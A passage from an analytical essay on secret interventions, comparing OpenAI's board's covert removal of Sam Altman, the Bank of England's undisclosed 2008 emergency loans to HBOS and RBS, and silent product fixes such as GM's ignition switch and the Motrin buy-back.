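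The drawback was that the directors decided without hearing Altman's answer to the accumulated charges. He might have shown that Murati had misunderstood a conversation, or that a lawyer really had said what Altman claimed. At the trial he said he disagreed with the witnesses who described him as dishonest. A hearing would have been hard to arrange in secret, but the four directors could have given him one after they had committed themselves and secured the documents. They could also have suspended him while lawyers investigated, as Market Basket's directors did with their chief executive two years later.

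Surprise helped the directors most inside the boardroom, where Altman might otherwise have persuaded one director or removed another before the vote. It did very little to stop him from rallying employees and Microsoft, which he managed even without a day's warning.

The law on notice would have only partly helped the directors who removed Altman. Foley & Lardner (2024) explain that Delaware corporation law applies in largely the same way to nonprofits such as OpenAI's parent. A Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive at a regular meeting without warning, but Altman and Brockman were also directors, so they had a claim to fair notice of any special meeting. Brockman said they received none. Sutskever's text was a bare request to talk, which seems closer to silence about the purpose than to the misleading invitations that Delaware judges have condemned. A judge might still have found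 the dismissal voidable, but Altman regained his job without suing, so no court decided.

### Hiding the plan from staff and Microsoft

Anyone the directors consulted might have told Altman. They seem to have been right to worry about Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman throughout the dispute and tried to hire him. An early call to Microsoft could easily have ended the plan to remove Altman.

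But the directors also misjudged how people would react to the vote. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but within three days nearly all of them had threatened to resign. He had worked with them for years, so unfamiliarity with the staff does not fully explain the mistake. The directors might have corrected it by sounding out a few respected managers, at some risk of a leak. They could also have prepared for a bad reaction without consulting anyone, for example by writing answers to the questions that employees and Microsoft were sure to ask.

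Murati was the most important person to prepare, and telling her more would have added little risk, because she had already supplied much of the evidence and knew of the dismissal the night before. The directors made her interim chief executive, but they don't seem to have secured her public support. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati didn't want the post unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's own endorsement would have done much to legitimize the decision.

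This criticism may be unfair to Murati. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity, which she could have wanted without wanting the board to fire him. She had listed her complaints in a September 2022 document and apparently shared them with Altman directly. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", and the memo had a section on what it called subtle retaliation for her feedback. Whatever she wanted, the four directors put her in charge without making sure she would defend their decision. By Monday morning, after exchanging 78 texts with Altman in fourteen hours, she was telling a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign.

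### Withholding the reasons

After the announcement, the directors no longer needed secrecy to keep anyone from blocking Altman's removal, but they still wouldn't give examples of what he had done. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes them as reluctant to say why they had fired him. Their Sunday statement added only that his behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

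Silence had some advantages. A detailed explanation would probably have exposed Murati, the interim chief executive, as a source, and it might have invited a lawsuit. Sutskever's failure to check the allegations also made them harder to defend in public, where people who knew what had actually happened could dispute them.

But several of the complaints did not depend on Murati. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley herself knew whether she had said that Toner should leave the board. After a dinner with investors, D'Angelo had asked questions that led the directors to discover that Altman owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though Altman said he didn't benefit from it. The directors could have given any of these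 examples on the first day. Toner didn't tell the ChatGPT story in a long public interview until May 2024, six months after the dispute ended.

In his testimony, Nadella agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive, but said that whenever he asked why the board had fired Altman, it "never gave me a specific answer". The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* also quotes him calling the whole attempt "amateur city". Employees had even less information, and they could reasonably infer from the board's silence that its reasons were weak.

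Giving specific reasons might not have changed the outcome. Nadella had a large investment to protect and trusted Altman to protect it. Murati's case is better evidence, because the directors did explain themselves to her. She texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons", and she kept working for his return. Employees who had not known about the complaints might have reacted differently, but the directors never gave them specific reasons.

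### How far safety was the motive

The dismissal counts as a safety intervention only if the directors were trying to prevent serious harm. Their complaints were about honesty and oversight, and several involved safety reviews. Many people assumed at the time that an alarming technical advance had frightened the directors, but Toner denied this in her 2024 interview. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that the following incidents contributed to the decision.

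| Complaint against Altman | Connection with safety |
|---|---|
| He delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | Direct: it affected who would oversee safety |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Direct: Toner later learned that it had approved only one |
| He didn't disclose a GPT-4 test in India that lacked safety board review | Direct: the test had bypassed the review |
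| He said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no such review | Direct, but the evidence was screenshots |
| He didn't tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Indirect: directors couldn't ask about the risks |
| He misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner | Indirect: it could have changed who sat on the board |

The safety board in the table was a committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. The list is poor evidence that safety was central, because a lawyer composed it and McCauley mostly answered yes. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo was also poor. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had previously thought he knew, based on secondhand information.

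OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond.

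The reviewers had access to more documents than any outsider, but the people who commissioned the review may not have been neutral. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who formed the committee in charge, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Heath reports that McCauley worried Taylor could not be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor himself may have raised his many connections to Altman as a concern. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. According to Reason (2026), the judge in Musk's suit partly granted a motion to exclude the review from evidence.

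The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale's finding rules out that the directors fired Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous, but not that they wanted a chief executive whose reports about dangerous products they could believe. McCauley said they had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. According to Reuters, Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour would not help anyone achieve a "grand goal" such as safe AGI. A hospital board might similarly dismiss a director for misreporting infection figures without knowing of any patient infected as a result.

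David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about nonprofit governance. He argued that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it needed none, the board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that Sutskever couldn't confirm. Still, the principle is sound, because a board that tolerates false reports about reviews will learn of a dangerous release too late.

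Other motives probably played a part too. Murati's complaints were about management, and many of Sutskever's were about how Altman treated executives, including Sutskever himself. Altman's attempt to remove Toner gave her a personal stake in the dispute. Nadella thought there may have been some "jealousies". The talks that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge, are weak evidence of the directors' motives for dismissing Altman, because they came after the dismissal and could reflect either a wish for safer leadership or partiality towards a rival. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but he didn't know who had approached whom. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles.

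The strongest case for treating safety as a real motive is therefore that the directors feared they could not oversee the company properly when more dangerous systems arrived. A fear of that kind justifies replacing a chief executive, but it seldom requires action within days. This weakens the argument for covert action, because the board had less reason to skip a week of checking than it would have had if a faulty model were about to go on sale.

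### Why the removal failed

Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of roughly 770 people, though the real holdings were surely very unequal. Those shares might become worthless if the company collapsed. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave credible, since they could expect to stay employed and perhaps recover some of their losses.

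Financial interest can't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever had about $4 billion at stake by that estimate, yet he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he wasn't worried about losing his shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she backed Altman's return because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft. According to the news site Sarkari Forms, she expected Microsoft to be even less devoted to safety. So some people who shared the directors' concerns opposed them once the company seemed likely to break up. Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty, self-interest, anger at the process or a judgment that Altman's return was now the safest outcome.

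In his deposition, Sutskever blamed the process, which he said was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. At the trial he added that the directors had received poor legal advice. His description fits the unchecked claims, the hurried search for a successor and the weekend of changing positions. It also helps OpenAI's defence, and Sutskever had a stake in the company that he said in May 2026 was worth about $7 billion. But he also stood by his criticism of Altman, which did not help OpenAI, and he was faulting a decision he had helped make.

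The dismissal was rushed even though Sutskever had considered it for a year, partly because he had spent that year waiting for a favourable majority on the board. Once he had one, any delay risked a leak or another change in the board's membership. A board that has the votes for only a short time has reason to hurry, but such a narrow majority is also a sign that the decision may not last. These directors prepared far more carefully for the vote than for the week that followed.

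The untested evidence hurt the board indirectly, because it left the directors with a long list of allegations they couldn't safely publish and may have made it easier to change Sutskever's mind. It probably did little to turn employees against the board, since hardly any of them had seen it. An independent lawyer could have interviewed three or four of the people named in the memo under a promise of confidentiality. The interviews would have carried some risk of alerting Altman, but they would have shown which allegations the board could still defend after he responded.

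The board's decision to hide its plan from Altman was the easiest part of the secrecy to defend. Hiding the plan from Microsoft before the vote was also reasonable, though the board should have called Nadella with specific reasons before he read the announcement. The board's worst choice was refusing to explain the dismissal afterwards, because secrecy no longer protected the vote and, for several days, only Altman's supporters offered a detailed account.

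In a 2024 article for the *Economist*, Toner and McCauley concluded from the episode that a company's self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but employees and an investor could make the company unworkable without the one they preferred. If Toner and McCauley are right, better evidence and a prompt explanation might have won over some of the staff without keeping Altman out. That is plausible, because Microsoft quickly offered to hire all of them. But the directors did not explain their reasons, so they never found out how many employees would have stayed after hearing them.

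## Emergency lending that central banks kept secret

OpenAI's directors could have explained themselves as soon as they had voted, but a central bank that rescues a commercial bank may have to stay silent for much longer, because an explanation can cause the failure that the loan is meant to prevent. In October 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent tens of billions of pounds to two of Britain's largest banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), and did not disclose the loans until November 2009. The news did not leak, both banks stayed open, and the Bank got all its money back. Few covert safety interventions have gone so well or left such good records. A former Bank official later examined the files, and a judge ruled on whether the secrecy had cost other people money.

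### How news of a rescue can start a run

*Emergency liquidity assistance* (ELA) is a central bank's loan to a bank that cannot fund itself but that the central bank judges solvent. Solvent banks can run out of cash because they borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. Depositors may ask for their money today, while mortgage borrowers repay over decades.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million and has £10 million in cash and £95 million in sound mortgages. It is solvent, with £5 million to spare, but a hurried sale of the mortgages would raise only 80% of their value. If depositors withdraw £30 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells £25 million of mortgages to raise the other £20 million. It then has £70 million in mortgages and owes £70 million, so any further withdrawal makes it insolvent. Even a depositor who knows the mortgages are sound should therefore withdraw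 if they expect others to withdraw more than £30 million.

A central bank can stop this by lending to the bank against its mortgages, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them cheaply. But anyone who hears of the loan learns that the bank couldn't raise the money elsewhere. The judgment in a lawsuit over the HBOS rescue, *Sharp & Other Claimants Listed in the GLO Register v Blank* (Norris, 2019), quotes the banker Bill Winters's warning that creditors may take such a loan as a sign of insolvency and stop lending. The loss of funding can then make the bank insolvent.

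An expert witness in the lawsuit acknowledged the argument that news of a loan could also calm people by showing that the central bank supports the borrower, but said that creditors in a frightened market try to get repaid before others. In August 2007, news that Barclays had borrowed £1.55 billion from a Bank of England overnight facility set off false rumours, even though the cause was purely technical.

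### Northern Rock, September 2007

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) explains that the bank had financed its growth by borrowing on wholesale markets rather than relying on savers. When those markets seized up in 2007, it asked the Bank of England for help.

The authorities considered lending to Northern Rock in secret but decided on September 11 that it was impossible. Northern Rock had made public statements about where it got its money, so hiding the loan might have misled investors in breach of European rules on market abuse (Plenderleith, 2012, *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*). Many traders would also have noticed such a large operation. The authorities therefore planned to announce the loan, but agreed to Northern Rock's request to wait until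 September 17. The BBC broke the news on September 13, and a run began at once.

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that oversees the Treasury and the Bank, later found that the authorities had no communications strategy. They also had not agreed on the terms of a guarantee for depositors, although they knew news of the loan might frighten people. The government announced a guarantee only on the evening of the fourth day after the run started. It nationalized the bank about five months later.

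Northern Rock is weaker evidence for secrecy than it seems. The committee thought that a prompt official announcement had a reasonable prospect of reassuring depositors. Instead, depositors learned of the rescue from a leak, and nobody was ready to explain it. Like OpenAI's directors, the authorities had prepared their action more carefully than their response to the reaction. A plan to act secretly, or even just to delay an announcement, needs a statement ready to issue within an hour of a leak.

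### The loans to HBOS and RBS

Money markets froze after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. According to Plenderleith, HBOS began borrowing from the Bank of England on October 1, and its debt peaked at £25.4 billion on November 13. It finished repaying on January 16, 2009. RBS borrowed from October 7 to December 16, partly in dollars. The two banks' combined debt peaked at £61.5 billion during the day on October 17. The Bank of England set no limit in advance because a cap could have caused the failure the Bank was trying to prevent.

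The Bank protected itself by taking mortgages and other loans as collateral. Their face value peaked at £66.1 billion for HBOS and £65.6 billion for RBS's sterling borrowing, and the Bank would lend only about half of face value on average. It also charged fees at an annual rate of 2% on the sterling lending. The fees came to £176.2 million, and the Bank kept £151.1 million of that.

The Treasury promised to cover losses only on lending added after October 13, so £50.9 billion of the £61.5 billion peak was at the Bank's own risk. Plenderleith counts this lending, together with another crisis programme, among the biggest risks to the Bank's balance sheet in its history. The New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* describes the lending as a way to fund the two banks until they could obtain new capital.

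The Bank structured the lending to keep it hidden. It lent Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, instead of cash. Since April it had been lending the same kind of bills to many banks under a public programme, the Special Liquidity Scheme, so traders who saw HBOS using them couldn't tell where they had come from. The swaps of bills for mortgages didn't appear on the Bank's weekly balance sheet, as a cash loan would have. Under a trust arrangement, the borrowers didn't have to publicly register the Bank's claim on their assets. The Bank's annual report included the fees but didn't identify them.

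Much of this was concealment rather than deception. A 1998 law allowed the Bank to leave such loans unidentified in its accounts, so Parliament had publicly approved that kind of secret beforehand, which gave it some second-order publicity. The public scheme is harder to classify. Plenderleith calls it "camouflage", and it worked because traders would assume that the bills came from it. But the Bank also had ordinary reasons to copy the scheme, since the borrowers already knew the procedure and the legal documents existed.

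### Who knew

| Person or group | When they learned of the loans |
|---|---|
| Chancellor of the Exchequer | Before the Bank lent |
| Transactions Committee of the Bank's Court | October 1, 2008 |
| Senior Lloyds executives | Early October 2008, in varying detail |
| The Bank's external auditors | February 2009 |
| Audit Committee of the Court | May 2009 |
| Rest of the Court | November 2009 |
| Chairs of two parliamentary committees | November 2009 |
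| Some of the officials who set interest rates | Not at the time |

The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, had the final say and authorized the loans. The Bank's governing board, called the Court, had 19 members, 16 of them outside directors. In 2007 the Court had set up a Transactions Committee of three outside directors for the governor to consult in emergencies. The committee met five times about these loans in October 2008. It could not veto them, but it was instrumental in getting the Bank to ask the Treasury to promise to cover losses.

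In November 2008 the other directors learned that the committee had met several times, but not what it had discussed about HBOS and RBS. The secret was therefore shallow, and they could at least have asked about it. Plenderleith considered the delay in telling them reasonable, partly because several sat on the boards of other financial institutions. That is a good reason to exclude those directors but not the rest, though any director could have leaked the news. If each of the 13 outside directors not on the committee had an independent 3% chance (an invented figure) of doing so, the chance of a leak would have been about 33%. That seems a large risk to take to tell them all, since the Court had already delegated its role and couldn't refuse the loans.

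Secrecy about one decision can also leave people badly informed about another that is theirs to make. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, had no say over the loans, but some of its members had to decide how far to cut rates without knowing that two huge banks were on emergency support. The committee cut rates by half a percentage point on October 8 and by another four percentage points over its next five meetings. Plenderleith doubted that the information would have made a material difference, because on October 8 the government also announced its plan to recapitalize the banks. But he accepted that it might have changed the members' view of how severe the crisis was.

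### Parliament's complaint

When the government takes on a liability that could cost taxpayers money, it must notify Parliament. If the matter is confidential, the convention is to tell the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the relevant departmental committee, in this case the Treasury Committee. Darling told neither. In Hansard's *Indemnity to Bank of England* (2009), he said he had shared the Bank's view that any leak would seriously endanger the financial system. He also thought the collateral made the risk to public money low.

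The Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Treasury had "flouted" the convention, according to UK Parliament's *Report on maintaining stability across the banking system released* (2010), and the committee's chairman complained that Parliament had waited 13 months to hear of an £18 billion liability. The Treasury Committee was more sympathetic. According to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010), it understood why Darling had wanted absolute secrecy after Northern Rock, but thought he had been too influenced by an assumption that he would have to notify the chairs of both committees in writing, and regretted that nobody had briefed them orally.

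The Treasury Committee's criticism seems right. Executives at Lloyds, the commercial bank about to buy HBOS, knew about special support for HBOS in October 2008. Telling two senior MPs as well would have added little to the risk of a leak. The MPs couldn't have stopped the loans, but they could have asked, from outside the government and the Bank, how long the secrecy needed to last.

Other politicians were angrier. Prospect's *Mervyn turns a tidy profit* (2009) quotes one who called the loans "a shocking cover-up", but argues that they were sound, profitable and in keeping with principles that central banks had followed since the nineteenth century. It adds that people who worked in the money markets were not surprised, because it was fairly easy to guess which banks had needed help. If so, the loans were less of a secret to traders than to MPs, which weakens the case for treating MPs as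 too great a risk to tell.

### Whether secrecy was right, and when it should have ended

In 2012 the Bank's Court commissioned Ian Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, to review the loans. Plenderleith concluded that the Bank had been right to try to keep them secret, given how fragile markets were and what had happened to Northern Rock. Nobody he interviewed suggested otherwise, but many of them had taken part in the events, which weakens that evidence. Still, he had unrestricted access to the Bank's records and was willing to criticize other parts of the operation.

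He also thought HBOS would very probably have had to close within days without the loans. This is a strong argument for lending, but it doesn't show that the Bank had to lend in secret. Nor can anyone separate the effect of the loans from that of the much larger government rescue that began a week later. The case for secrecy rests on a judgment about how depositors and creditors would have reacted if they had known, which nobody could safely test in October 2008.

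The length of the secrecy is harder to defend. The Bank disclosed the loans on November 24, 2009, ten months after HBOS had repaid the last of its debt. Plenderleith lists several earlier occasions when disclosure might have been possible, including the passage of a new banking law in February 2009 and the publication of the Bank's annual report in May. Officials considered disclosure from time to time but had no regular process for deciding when to do it. They acted partly because the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, planned to publish a report covering the loans on December 4. In that report, the National Audit Office (2009) said the emergency support peaked at more than £60 billion.

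Plenderleith proposed disclosing emergency loans once the borrower has found a lasting way to survive without the loan and the financial system is stable enough to absorb the news. He thought it reasonable for the Bank to wait until it was confident of both, and he took the markets' muted reaction in November as support for its judgment. But markets would probably have reacted the same way if the Bank had waited months longer than necessary.

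Since then, the authorities have adopted a procedure for any emergency loan that the Treasury insures. The Chancellor briefs both committee chairs orally when the Bank makes the loan. Every three months, the Chancellor and the governor discuss whether they can disclose the loan, after a committee inside the Bank makes a recommendation. Plenderleith recommended a similar quarterly review for loans that the Treasury doesn't insure. The Bank also prepared communications plans for a planned disclosure and for a leak.

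A quarterly review makes officials find a new reason for silence instead of relying on the old one, though it doesn't force them to disclose. Its weakness is that the people who kept the secret also decide when to end it. The Public Accounts Committee had wanted a stronger outside check, and asked for the head of the National Audit Office to see the documents and attend the chair's briefing. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Sixth to the Ninth and the Twelfth Reports* (2010) promised oral briefings and a confidential record, but said only that the government would keep the auditor "informed".

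To make future operations easier to keep secret, Plenderleith also recommended that the Bank, at a suitable time, stop publishing its weekly balance sheet. He wanted banks to regularly sell or lend out some of their liquid assets so that unusual sales during a rescue would attract less notice. He still doubted that the Bank could hide another operation as well as it had in 2008, when chaos in the markets made concealment much easier.

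### What Lloyds shareholders did not know

Lloyds TSB agreed to take over HBOS on September 18, 2008, with the government's encouragement. Nine days later, HBOS warned the chairman of Lloyds that it might be unable to open the following Monday, according to the judge's summary of a later lawsuit, *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (Judiciary of England and Wales). Lloyds made available up to £10 billion of its own money to keep HBOS going, and its senior executives soon learned that the Bank of England was also helping.

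On November 3, Lloyds sent its shareholders a circular recommending the takeover. It described how reserves of good-quality assets helped HBOS through periods of stress, but did not mention the Bank's emergency loans or the £10 billion facility from Lloyds. HBOS's debt to the Bank peaked on November 13, and six days later Lloyds shareholders approved the takeover with 96% of the votes cast. When the Bank disclosed the loans, City AM's *Bank gave secret 62bn loan to HBOS and RBS* quoted the MP Michael Fallon's complaint that the shareholders had been "kept in the dark".

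About 5,800 Lloyds shareholders sued the bank and five former directors for some £385 million. Directors who ask shareholders to vote must give them enough information to make an informed decision. The defendants argued that the loans to HBOS were immaterial because the combined bank wouldn't need them after the takeover. The judge, Norris, found the question difficult but ruled that the circular should have mentioned both the Bank of England's loans and the facility from Lloyds. HBOS had run short of the collateral that the public schemes accepted, and the combined bank would have to use some of its new capital to fix that weakness.

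Norris faulted the directors for never properly considering whether to disclose the Bank's loans and for not telling the solicitors who drafted the circular that the loans existed, but he did not think they had deliberately concealed them. He also thought they could have disclosed the loans without causing alarm. The circular might have said that HBOS relied partly on "other bilateral fully collateralised Bank facilities" and that the combined bank wouldn't need them. Professional investors would probably have understood this, but a retired employee with a few hundred shares might not have noticed it. Wording bland enough to prevent a panic may therefore also leave many people uninformed.

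### Why the shareholders recovered nothing

To win damages, the shareholders had to show that disclosure would have stopped the takeover. They argued that the directors would have abandoned the deal rather than disclose the loans, that HBOS's share price would have collapsed, or that shareholders would have voted no.

Norris rejected all three arguments. The directors believed in the takeover, and they could not have abandoned it without explaining why, which would have revealed the loans anyway. He also doubted that the government and the Bank could have stopped the directors from disclosing what they thought shareholders were entitled to know.

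The claimants pointed to the run on Northern Rock and the authorities' own fears in 2008 as evidence of how disclosure would have affected the share price. Norris thought HBOS's position was different because investors already knew it was in trouble, the takeover gave it a future, and the government had promised to do whatever was necessary to support the banks. He also thought a careful statement would have been less frightening than a leak. He expected that some creditors would have withdrawn money at first, but that the Bank would have replaced it. He thought HBOS shares would probably have fallen by 10% to 15%.

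The one real event he could use for comparison was a newspaper report on November 9, 2008, that revealed the facility from Lloyds. Neither bank's share price changed significantly, but the comparison is imperfect because Lloyds didn't confirm the story and the newspaper didn't know about the Bank's loans.

The voting figures were the shareholders' biggest obstacle. Holders of about 3.1 billion shares had voted, with only 125 million shares cast against the takeover. To defeat it, holders of another 1.4 billion shares would have had to change sides. The claimants who testified that they would have switched held, on a generous estimate, 0.55% of the voting shares. Shareholders usually follow a board's recommendation, and the most influential firm that advised them on voting had supported the deal.

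Norris's findings are consistent with Plenderleith's view that secrecy was right, because the two men were applying different standards. Suppose that disclosure had a 20% chance of destroying HBOS and spreading panic to other banks. A central bank could reasonably stay silent to avoid that risk, but a civil court, which decides what would probably have happened, would find that HBOS would have survived. It is therefore hard for people left uninformed to recover anything, because they must prove that the truth would probably have changed the outcome, even though a fairly small risk can justify keeping it from them.

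The remedy sought also matters. Delaware judges have undone board decisions without requiring proof that an excluded director would have changed the outcome, and an English court can order a new shareholder meeting if people voted under a misapprehension. But the claimants wanted money, years after the two banks had merged, so they had to prove a loss. In law, the secrecy caused them no loss, although it denied them the chance to weigh a relevant fact in a decision that belonged to them.

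Norris thought it essential that central banks be able to act covertly when necessary. He suggested that directors might not have to endanger the whole financial system to inform their own shareholders, but he left the question open because the Lloyds directors had not made that argument. The authorities' position was that Lloyds's directors had to decide what to disclose. A better plan would have listed everyone who had to make a separate decision while the secret lasted and set out what to tell them.

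### Other central banks

A simpler example of secrecy is the US Federal Reserve's unannounced meeting in Washington on Saturday, October 6, 1979, when its policy committee adopted a much tougher approach to inflation. The committee's members attended, argued and voted, so the secrecy surprised the markets without excluding the people responsible. Traders learned of the decision that evening, so the secrecy lasted only hours. Few rescue loans can be disclosed that quickly, because the borrower may remain vulnerable for months.

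The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to publish the names of banks that use its regular lending facility about two years after they borrow. The Federal Reserve must also report emergency lending to Congress within seven days, although it can ask that the borrowers' names go only to the leaders of the relevant committees. With such rules, a central bank that borrows abroad can't fully control when its own secrets come out. The act also required a large release of crisis records in December 2010. The Bank of England's *Federal Reserve Bank Swap Line Disclosure* (2010) acknowledged that those records revealed four transactions with the Federal Reserve that had supported the dollar loans to RBS.

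Under a fixed disclosure date, unlike Britain's quarterly review, nobody can keep postponing the release, and outsiders can't infer anything from the delay. But the date could fall during another crisis, and a bank that knows it will be named may wait too long to borrow. A fixed deadline with a narrow exception still seems the better rule for secret loans whose danger has passed.

European rules on disclosure to investors have also changed since Northern Rock. Banks can now delay disclosing a need for emergency loans if their regulator agrees that the delay protects financial stability. An amendment that took effect in June 2026 revised the separate, general test for delays by any listed company. The test is now whether the undisclosed information contradicts the company's latest public statement on the same subject. Such a contradiction resembles the difficulty Northern Rock faced in 2007.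 The amendment doesn't bind British banks because Britain has left the European Union.

In March 2023, Credit Suisse publicly announced that it would borrow up to 50 billion Swiss francs from the Swiss National Bank. Customers kept withdrawing money, and within days the government arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. This supports the Bank of England's fear that news of a loan may fail to reassure people, though Credit Suisse had already suffered years of scandals and losses. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry, which reported in December 2024, found that too much secrecy had also caused problems. Fear of leaks had restricted what the cabinet as a whole learned about the bank's condition in late 2022, so the members who would have to approve any rescue had too little information to make good use of the months they had to prepare.

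## Product defects corrected without telling users

A central bank can argue that news of its loan would hurt the people it is trying to protect, and manufacturers have argued the same about product defects. In a *silent fix*, a company corrects a dangerous flaw for future customers without telling people who own the old version. If a kettle maker strengthens a handle that can snap, new customers are safer, but people with last year's kettle still pour boiling water with the weak handle.

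In a *recall*, the company announces the defect and offers a repair, replacement or refund. Under an *embargo*, the people preparing a repair keep the defect secret until an agreed date, then publish the defect and the repair together. In a silent fix, unlike either of these, the company does not warn existing users.

The usual reason for secrecy is that someone would otherwise block the intervention. This rarely applies to a silent fix, because customers can't stop a company from improving its own product. To justify its silence, the company therefore has to show that the news would harm others and not just the company, for instance by frightening people into needless surgery or showing criminals how to attack.

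### A new switch under an old part number

The ignition key turned too easily in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors cars. A heavy key ring or a knock could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and could disable the airbags. An internal chronology by General Motors (2014) shows that staff recorded the problem in October 2004 and closed the file without action because the part met requirements.

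In late 2005 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, discussed a stronger spring and plunger with Delphi, which supplied the ignition switch. He approved the new design in April 2006, and it went into production some time after June 26, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. McSwain Engineering (2014) found that turning the key out of "run" took 9.24 newton-centimetres of torque in a 2005 switch and 17.57 in a new replacement part.

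DeGiorgio left the part number unchanged. Factories, dealers and investigators use part numbers to tell which version of a component a car contains, so GM's records now suggested that the older and newer cars had identical switches. A GM employee later noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch, as DeGiorgio had. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that DeGiorgio denied making a change when asked in 2009. The unchanged part number seemed to support his denial. An unchanged switch couldn't explain why only the older cars were failing, so investigators had reason to look for another cause. GM opened another investigation in August 2011 that lasted more than two years.

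Mark Hood, an engineer working for the lawyer of a family whose daughter had died in a Cobalt, discovered the change by buying ignition columns from different years and taking them apart to compare them. NBC News' *GM Changed Ignition Part Without Telling Drivers, Regulators* reports that the spring and plunger had together grown by only about 1.6 millimetres. According to General Motors' chronology, Delphi confirmed the change in October 2013. The recall began in February 2014, almost eight years after DeGiorgio had approved the fix. A month later GM had to extend it to newer cars, because repair shops might have fitted them with leftover switches of the old design.

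GM at first counted 13 deaths, and it dismissed 15 people, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, and in 2015 the company agreed to forfeit $900 million to the US government. GM had estimated that replacing the switches would cost $37.7 million. The unchanged part number hid the investigators' best clue, but it didn't cause all of those deaths, since some people died before 2006 and GM missed many other warnings.

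Nobody has established why DeGiorgio kept the old part number. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), written by a former prosecutor GM commissioned to investigate, describes the committees that reviewed changes to cars already in production. An engineer who had watched such committees reject one remedy after another might well have preferred to repair the switch quietly. DeGiorgio says he doesn't remember authorizing the change. Insurance Journal (2014) notes that emails describing the new part went to a handful of engineers in other departments, so he doesn't seem to have hidden it very thoroughly. Whether he was evasive or careless, drivers of the older cars had no way to know that a safer switch existed.

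### Motrin in 2009 and Tylenol in 1982

In November 2008, Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary McNeil learned that some Motrin painkiller tablets weren't dissolving properly and might not work as expected. The companies sent contractors to 5,000 convenience stores to buy the tablets back. Good Morning America quotes an email in which McNeil's president approved the plan: "Let's make this happen ASAP." A memo told the buyers to act like regular customers and never to mention a recall, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World.

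The contractors knew they were collecting a defective product, but they deceived the shopkeepers by posing as ordinary customers. People who had already taken a packet home learned nothing about the defect. A public notice would have helped them, which buying up the remaining stock could not do.

What the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew is disputed. Johnson & Johnson said the agency had been aware of the contractors' work. The House Oversight Committee's *New documents prove FDA knew and misled Congress* agrees, but also quotes the FDA's reply that the agency was unaware of the scheme when it began and that critics were quoting documents selectively. At a hearing in September 2010, Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's deputy commissioner, conceded that the agency should have acted sooner to halt the purchases (Associated Press, 2010), but said regulators hadn't known that the recall was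 deceptive (Medical Xpress, 2010). Community Catalyst's *This was not one of our best moments* reports that Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, William Weldon, admitted at the same hearing that the company had not notified the FDA of a sweep of purchases in April.

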